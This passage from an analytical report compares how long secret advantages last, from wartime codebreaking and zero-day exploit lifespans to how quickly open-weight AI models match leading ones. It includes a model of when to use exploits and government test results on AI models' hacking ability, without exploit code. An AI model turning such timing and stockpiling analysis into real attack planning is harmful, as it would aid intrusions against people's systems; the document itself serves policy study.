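| Recorded Soviet messages | The end of the project | About 35 years |

Some systems lasted longer than others partly because targets were slow to suspect a leak or could not distribute replacements. Either government could have changed its cipher much earlier if it had known. A target has less control when the opponent's advantage is a secret method. It may defend a particular system, as the IBM designers did, but the opponent will still know the mathematics.

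Codebreakers recovered when the new system had the same weakness as the old one. JN-25's new books still reused additives, so the Americans could rebuild them from new traffic. The Germans did not solve the replacements for the attaché code and Naval Cypher No. 3, and the Americans were still struggling with high-level Soviet ciphers years after 1948. The Enigma record therefore gives too favourable a picture of recovery in general, though these cases are too few and too different to give a success rate.

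A secret AI training technique most resembles a secret method. It works inside the developer's own data centres, so rivals can end the developer's exclusive use of it only by learning it too. How quickly that happens in AI has to be measured directly. Public-key cryptography is a closer match than differential cryptanalysis because it let its discoverers build something new, while differential cryptanalysis is an attack, useful only against ciphers that remain vulnerable to it. GCHQ could use public-key methods just as well after 1976 as before. Similarly, a company whose rivals rediscover its training technique keeps both the technique and the models it has already trained. Hut 8, by contrast, could not read any new U-boat messages once it could no longer break Shark.

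## Models of when to use a perishable advantage, and data on software exploits

By shooting down Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in April 1943, the Americans risked exposing the codebreaking that had revealed his route. Japanese officers might have suspected their naval code and replaced it. Waiting for a better occasion to use the intelligence would also have been risky, because a routine codebook change could have ended American access to Japanese messages first.

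The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same choice in many other settings. His examples of resources for surprise include cracked codes, spies, double agents, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedure. He modelled when a rational actor should risk such a resource and when to keep it for a more important event. He also warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. An opponent who follows his advice saves its surprises for major crises, so its predictable behaviour in minor ones is a poor guide to how it will act in major ones.

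### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this model to computer attacks. They define a resource as a means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. It might be an insider, or it might rely on zero-days, software flaws for which nobody has published a fix. Two probabilities describe how perishable it is:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period, say a year from now, if its owner uses it today.
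- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work then if its owner does not use it today.

Stealth is normally lower than persistence because using a resource gives the target a chance to notice it. Both are lower when the target is a vigilant organisation that installs every software update.

The owner knows this year's stakes, s, and how often larger and smaller stakes occur, but not when they will come. The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. A low threshold allows frequent use, while a high one preserves the resource for major events. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year and G the average gain when they do. Let w be today's value of a dollar received next year, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. The value of the resource, V, is then

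V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers the years in which the owner uses the resource, gains G and keeps the resource with probability S. The other covers the years in which the owner waits and keeps it with probability P. V appears on both sides because a resource that survives is worth as much next year as it was this year. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. If the owner uses the resource on a roll of 3 or more, q is 4/6 and G is the average of 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 4.5. The value is 3 ÷ (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives this table.

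| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Chance of use in a year | Average gain from use | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The owner does best by waiting for a 3. Holding out for a 6 is far worse than acting every year, because the resource will probably expire before a 6 comes up.

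The recursion also gives a rule for each occasion. Using the resource is worth s + wSV and saving it is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08, so a roll of 2 is just too low. The difference P − S is the extra risk of losing the resource by using it. If persistence stays at 0.8 and stealth rises to 0.7, the owner should act even on a 1. The same is true if persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, because the resource will almost certainly be gone next year anyway. If persistence is 1 and stealth is 0.5, the owner should wait for a 4.

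When to act also depends on how the stakes are distributed. For a thief selling stolen credit card numbers, the stakes are about the same every year, so there is no reason to wait. In international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the stakes for the six rolls are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence still at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the owner should act on only the top three rolls rather than the top four.

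### Fitting the model to real attacks

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Stuxnet used four zero-days, which probably made its persistence low. If an attack needs four flaws and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, the attack has only a 66 per cent chance. Stuxnet was also stealthy. It damaged the centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, kept the control panel from showing the change, and escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and Stuxnet's makers apparently used it as soon as they could.

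Axelrod and Iliev give China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 as an example of bad timing. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics manufacturers need, and it cut them off after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China would have kept its power to coerce its customers for years if it had not used that power, and that it should have waited for a more important dispute.

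The other two cases are less convincing. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and was finishing the clean-up within four days. Such low stealth should have made Iran wait, but Axelrod and Iliev explain that the stakes were high because Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They suggest that the Chinese army spied on American companies in ordinary years because it expected its tools to expire soon or some targets not to notice.

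In both cases they infer the stakes or the probabilities from the decision they are trying to explain. Outsiders can rarely tell how much an operation was worth to the government that ordered it, so the model can fit almost any timing. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin built a competing model that they say has fewer hard-to-measure quantities and also fits four real cases. With so few cases, a good fit is weak evidence for either model.

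### Acting on decrypts

The model is more useful for explaining why governments acted on some decrypts and not on others. When the Admiralty routed a convoy around a line of U-boats, the U-boats saw no ships, which could happen for many reasons. Using decrypts this way was therefore fairly stealthy and made sense even when only a few ships were at risk. A raid to seize cipher documents would have been much more conspicuous. The raid for Shark material that the British apparently ruled out in 1942 might have restored one source, but it would have endangered Dolphin, which was still producing intelligence.

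Publishing decrypts has a stealth close to zero, so the rule becomes s ≥ wPV. Publication has to be worth at least as much as everything the source would produce in future. The British government's publication of Soviet telegrams in the 1920s probably did not meet that test.

A government can also raise the stealth of its actions. Before attacking a supply convoy it has found through decrypts, it can send a reconnaissance aircraft for the crews to see, so that they think the aircraft found them. In the die example with persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 more than doubles the value of the source, from 4.29 to 9.46.

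Low persistence explains some bold uses of decrypts. Before the Battle of Midway, the Americans were going to lose most of their access to the Japanese code whether or not they sent carriers to meet the attack, so acting on the decrypts risked little of their current access. But it could have made the Japanese navy suspicious enough to adopt a stronger system instead of new books for the old one.

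The model fits wartime codebreaking imperfectly because it assumes that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful over very short intervals, and in a war one month of high stakes usually follows another. A codebreaker who waits for an exceptional month may miss many good ones.

The model also treats a lost resource as worthless, although Bletchley Park's staff, machines and files often let it regain access. Suppose that an owner who loses the resource is still in a position worth R, because it has a fair chance of finding another way in. Only V − R is then at risk, and the rule becomes

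s ≥ w(P − S)(V − R).

The greater an organisation's capacity to replace what it loses, the more freely it can use what it has.

### Revealing a secret on purpose

A secret weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but a rival that learns of it may develop a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study this trade-off in long peacetime competitions, focusing on clandestine capabilities, which are military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that they are disputing what they regard as the conventional wisdom about disclosing such assets.

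Green and Long argue that states are more likely to signal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Both conditions fit the rule above. If the adversary can't respond, revealing the capability hardly reduces its chance of surviving, so S is close to P. If the owner can produce a duplicate, R is close to V. In either case the owner loses almost nothing by revealing the capability, so even a small political gain justifies it.

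A state that has broken a rival's cipher usually has reason to keep this secret, because the rival can easily respond. Any government that controls its own communications can change its ciphers, as the Soviet government did after seeing its telegrams in print. A state would have more reason to reveal an advantage that its rival could not remove by changing its own practices, such as a large stock of weapons or a better-trained force.

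### How long secret exploits last

All these models assume that the owner knows the probabilities. Codebreakers could not look them up, but researchers have since estimated some of them for software exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, covers 2002 to March 2016 and uses records of 207 zero-day exploits. The records came from an anonymous group of specialists that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. Some BUSBY researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of the group's products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for part of a state's stockpile.

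By the end of the period, outsiders had publicly disclosed 75 of the underlying flaws and BUSBY itself had disclosed 8. Another 66 were still secret in products that their makers maintained, and 13 were in products that would receive no more updates. Developers had removed 21 by rewriting the code, without recognising them as security flaws. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

Some flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out of the average would have made exploits look too short-lived. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, which counts an exploit whose flaw is still secret as having lasted at least until the end of the study. They applied it to 127 exploits with suitable records and measured lifespan from the discovery of the flaw to its public exposure.

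| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time by which a quarter were public | 1.5 years |
| Time by which half were public | 5.1 years |
| Average life | 6.9 years |
| Time by which three-quarters were public | 9.5 years |

The average is less reliable than the median, because Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve beyond the data to calculate it. Even so, an exploit that its owner kept secret had about an even chance of lasting five years, which contradicts the common idea that exploits usually perish quickly.

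Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders rediscover flaws in a stockpile. If the owner checks once a year and discards the exploits that have become public, the typical loss is about 5.7 per cent a year. The loss is under 1 per cent between checks made every 90 days, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

The survival results give a median life of 5.1 years, which corresponds to a loss of about 13 per cent a year, more than the yearly rate. One reason may be that the survival estimate leaves out flaws in abandoned or rewritten products, while the yearly rate appears to include them. The yearly rate also varied widely. A sensible range for annual persistence is therefore about 0.87 to 0.94.

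Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost most of their exploits because programmers changed the code. Hut 8 had lost its weather cribs in a similar way, when a new edition of the weather book came out. The developers said they lost some other exploits when another researcher found the same flaw. None of them thought a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it, but customers did not tell them when or how they used the exploits. The survival estimate leaves out the 21 exploits lost when code was rewritten, so it somewhat overstates how long exploits remain useful against current software.

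BUSBY could often replace an exploit quickly once it had found another suitable flaw. It took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. It finished 71 per cent of its exploits within a month, though one took 955 days. These figures exclude the search for the flaw, which depends on scarce skills. People in the industry guessed that there were between 300 and 3,000 top-tier researchers worldwide.

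Ablon and Bogart could not identify in advance which exploits would last. Survival did not differ significantly by type of flaw, platform or kind of exploit. Survival curves were nearly identical for closed software and for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. With only 127 exploits, however, the study could have missed real differences.

All these estimates come from one group, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Exploits in other collections may have different lifespans. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers, and the seven that became public lasted less than a year and a half on average.

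Governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret want to know whether an adversary will find it, but the study can't measure this directly because an adversary may keep the discovery secret too. Ablon and Bogart use public disclosure as a proxy and admit that this rests on a weak assumption. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same criticism and adds that the proxy might even overestimate the risk. The error could go either way if adversaries look for different flaws from public researchers.

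### Exploits that defenders caught

Data on flaws that defenders have found suggest much shorter lives. Another RAND report, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, covers 233 flaws from 2014 to August 2022. Most came from a Google list of zero-days that attackers had exploited. Because records rarely show when a flaw first appeared, Tierney and colleagues measured each flaw's life from the last major software update before its discovery to the release of a fix.

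| Product | Flaws | Median life (days) | Average life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software, including browsers | 98 | 63 | 126 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Phones | 20 | 91 | 132 |
| Business IT infrastructure | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Home networking equipment | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |

The average for all 233, including four smaller groups not in this table, is about 229 days. That is less than a tenth of the average for BUSBY's exploits, but every flaw in the later study had already been found and fixed, while many of BUSBY's remained secret. The later study's method also understates how long older flaws lasted. If a flaw had been in a browser for five years and the browser had a major update last month, the count would start last month. The figures are better evidence of differences between products than of how long an attacker can expect an exploit to last.

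Even those differences are uncertain, because only 18 of the flaws were in the two infrastructure groups, though flaws in those groups did last significantly longer than those in most of the others. Tierney and colleagues found that makers of phone software issued minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial control systems. Each update can remove a flaw, even if nobody has noticed it.

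A state that relies on perishable access must keep paying to replace it. Tierney and colleagues used their estimates to calculate what it would cost the Marine Corps to keep at least five cyber weapons working at all times. In most of their scenarios, the Corps would need 100 capabilities over five years, at a cost of between $125 million and $375 million. If each capability was complex and lasted only from one minor update to the next, it would need 200, at a cost of about $625 million. These are rough figures, based partly on prices that a private company advertised for zero-days.

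This expense may be one reason Smeets concludes in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers. Smeets develops six propositions about why some weapons last longer than others. They concern the type of flaw, the access a weapon requires, its payload (the part that carries out the attacker's purpose), and the characteristics of the attacker and defender.

The evidence supports some of these factors better than others. BUSBY's records showed no clear effect from the type of flaw. The payload clearly mattered in two of Axelrod and Iliev's cases. The attack on Aramco destroyed data and was soon discovered, while Stuxnet disguised the damage it did. Smeets suggests the limited life of cyberweapons may also explain why states use them less often than espionage tools. Spying can leave the target's computers working normally, so the target has less reason to look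 for an intruder.

Even after somebody publishes a fix for a software flaw, an attacker may still be able to exploit it against organisations that are careless about installing fixes. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws were still unpatched a month later. They think Chinese espionage could continue despite frequent discovery because many targets had not installed fixes for known flaws.

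The most recent of these measurements end in August 2022, too early to show how AI systems that find software flaws have affected exploit lifetimes or the speed of patching. Axelrod and Iliev's analysis of the zero-day market suggests that faster searching would lower persistence, because someone else would be more likely to find a flaw before its owner used it. Owners should then use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes. Faster searching could also make a lost exploit easier to replace, which is another reason not to wait.

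The available figures for the period before AI allow a rough comparison of saving an exploit with using it. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. If defenders were equally likely to detect an attack on any day, it would have about a 31 per cent chance of lasting a year. BUSBY's exploits had a roughly 87 to 94 per cent chance of lasting that long. The chance may be even higher for unused exploits, since some of BUSBY's customers presumably used what they bought.

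With these numbers, and stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the best policy in the model is to wait for 16 or 32, which would come up about one year in three. The 312-day average includes only attacks that somebody eventually detected, so an exploit's real chance of surviving use may be higher. An unused secret exploit can last for years, but once its owner uses it, its life depends mainly on how soon the target detects it.

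## How quickly rivals have matched leading AI models

A lead in AI usually ends when rivals build a model that can do the same things, whereas a secret exploit stops working when the target fixes the flaw. Most measurements of how long rivals take to catch up compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models now mostly come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so people often use the same figures to estimate America's lead over China.

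OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched it. Estimates of the lag have since fallen to between about three and nine months, and they vary partly because researchers define and measure it differently.

### Epoch AI's index

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight AI models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.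 An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

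Whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro depends on the standard used. Its estimated score was 151.6, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the uncertainty in each score was several points.

Epoch also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so at that pace open models were about eight months behind. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months.

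The lead of one American company over another, which none of these figures measures, can be very small. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Their ECI scores were 155.3, 156.6 and 156.1, too close to rank the models with confidence.

### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Their developers may be tuning them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks could overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a model may perform worse than on its developer's own service.

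CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

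CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

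The difference depends heavily on the benchmark, as these results from CAISI's evaluation show.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
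| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Preparation for public benchmarks can't explain all of this, because the hacking puzzles come from a public collection. The mathematics and science tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro already gets 97 per cent, a much stronger model can beat it by at most three points.

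For the same reason, small percentage gaps can mislead. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind their American rivals in early October, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate came from LiveBench, on which a new DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting such a difference into months requires knowing how fast LiveBench scores have been rising.

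CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a slightly shorter lag. It rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, level in overall capabilities with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark Z.ai could not have trained on.

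### Hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

The institute first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how compiled software operates. The easiest tasks were for people with little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

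The open models did less well on long attacks. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model starts inside a corporate network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber capability.

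AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model may also have stalled because it could not keep to a long plan, even if it knew enough about hacking to take the next step.

The followers were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though more attempts might not get it past a step beyond its ability.

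Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the most cyber-capable American models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The American models' average score in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

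| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models managed six or seven.

Kimi K3 could be far behind the best models in capability but only a few months behind in time, so these large gaps don't show that the lag in months had grown. AISI had observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, only three months before Kimi K3 appeared. In CAISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, not far above Kimi K3's 32. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2's score changed from 21 to 24 per cent between the two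 assessments.

Later estimates don't show that open models were still catching up. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. In September Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Both lags are longer than most of AISI's estimates, but the tests are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

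In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. The forecast relied partly on new restrictions whose effects had hardly begun to appear. On one widely used index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but a recent change in the index's method had slightly hurt Chinese models.

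### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Measurements of lag don't explain how a follower catches up. Outsiders could observe the spread of one secret method, OpenAI's way of training models to reason. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which wrote out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and that results improved when it trained the model more this way or let it spend longer on each problem. But it didn't publish the details of its method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

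DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not catch up with closed models. DeepSeek's own results put R1 level with the full version of o1 on competition mathematics, so the size of the lag depends heavily on the test.

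DeepSeek used a simple recipe. It gave V3, its general language model, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training made above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. For example, if two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

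DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work. For R1, DeepSeek made the output easier to read by starting with a few thousand worked examples and adding further rounds of training.

Much of this was already public. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, and DeepSeek had published its method of comparing groups of attempts in February 2024. OpenAI's announcement revealed that reinforcement learning on such reasoning worked well at a large scale. DeepSeek still had to find out that a strong base model and automatically checked answers were enough. GCHQ's rivals in public-key cryptography had no such hint, because GCHQ had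 kept even the existence of its discovery secret. Outsiders still don't know how closely DeepSeek's training method resembles OpenAI's.

It is less certain how much distillation helped DeepSeek. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied using OpenAI's outputs to teach R1 to reason, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which would have made it difficult to copy directly. R1-Zero also learned to reason without worked examples, so DeepSeek probably didn't need distillation to discover the method. Text from OpenAI's models may still have made V3 a better starting point for R1.

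A model that matches a leading model's test scores may still be less useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's commercially successful models. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the paper is broadly right, followers took much longer to match the leaders' practical usefulness than R1's test scores suggested.

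### How knowledge reaches rivals

The publication of R1 spread OpenAI's kind of reasoning model to everyone else. A developer can keep its methods from spreading this way by publishing less, as OpenAI did with o1, but it can't stop rivals from discovering them independently. Rivals may learn which line of research is worth pursuing just from a model's announcement.

Staff who change employers also carry knowledge with them. The founder of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent, another Chinese technology company, both returned from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that such examples are unrepresentative. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power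 for experiments. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus but weaker evidence against the spread of secrets, since one well-informed person could reveal a method.

A company can learn more directly from a closed model by using it as a customer. To distil the model, the company sends it many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek openly distilled R1, using its outputs to train smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. If the answers include the reasoning, the company's model can learn the steps as well as the result. Distillation can't transfer abilities that users of the stronger model don't see, and it can't begin until the follower has access to that model.

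In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, an Anthropic model, to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of that skill.

The explanation is possible, but the test results don't establish it. Kimi K3 came out soon after a jump in American cyber capabilities, so it might have trailed even if Moonshot had distilled nothing. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had a different profile. CAISI found that it matched a four-month-old model in cyber capability and a six-month-old one overall.

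Developers tried to make distillation harder in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and that the growing practice of hiding a model's reasoning was reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress. If they are right, these defences will make little difference to the lag. Otherwise, effective defences should slow the next Chinese models, though existing models will keep what they have already learned.

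Theft is the hardest to measure of the ways rivals catch up. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutions don't show how often theft succeeds, because victims may not notice it or may choose not to report it.

Similar leaks happen in other industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers how quickly rivals learned about their new technology, and published the results in 1985 in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* Rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, which competitors could buy and take apart. Sources of leaks included patents, suppliers, customers,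 staff who changed jobs, and conversations between engineers.

The lag of four to eight months in AI is shorter than the year Mansfield found typical, though the two figures measure different things. Mansfield measured how long rivals took to get the information, while the AI lag also includes the time needed to train a comparable model, which makes its shortness more striking. But a short lag is poor evidence that secrets leak quickly, because a follower can match the leader's scores with a different method and never learn the leader's secret.

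### How much of a lead is "secret sauce"

A secret matters less if rivals can make up for it with more computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to separate the effects of secrets and computing power. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the amount of compute used to train it. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data.

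If y is a model's score between 0 and 1, adjusted for guessing, and c is its training compute, their regression is

ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + 0.789 log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The developer term is the "secret sauce", an advantage that one company's models have over rivals' models trained with the same compute at about the same time. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

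Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The same coefficient converts the other terms into equivalent amounts of compute. The term for the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.692 higher than the term for the first, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so shared progress was as useful as 7.5 times as much compute. By the same calculation, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Company differences accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in performance.

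Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared two small models that scored just over 15 per cent, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. The table shows how much each part of the regression contributed, in log-odds.

| Source of change | Best models: 30.2% to 84.6% | Small models: 16.6% to 18.0% |
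|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, enough by itself to account for the whole improvement. In the regression, compute explained 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's. The study based its headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier on these results.

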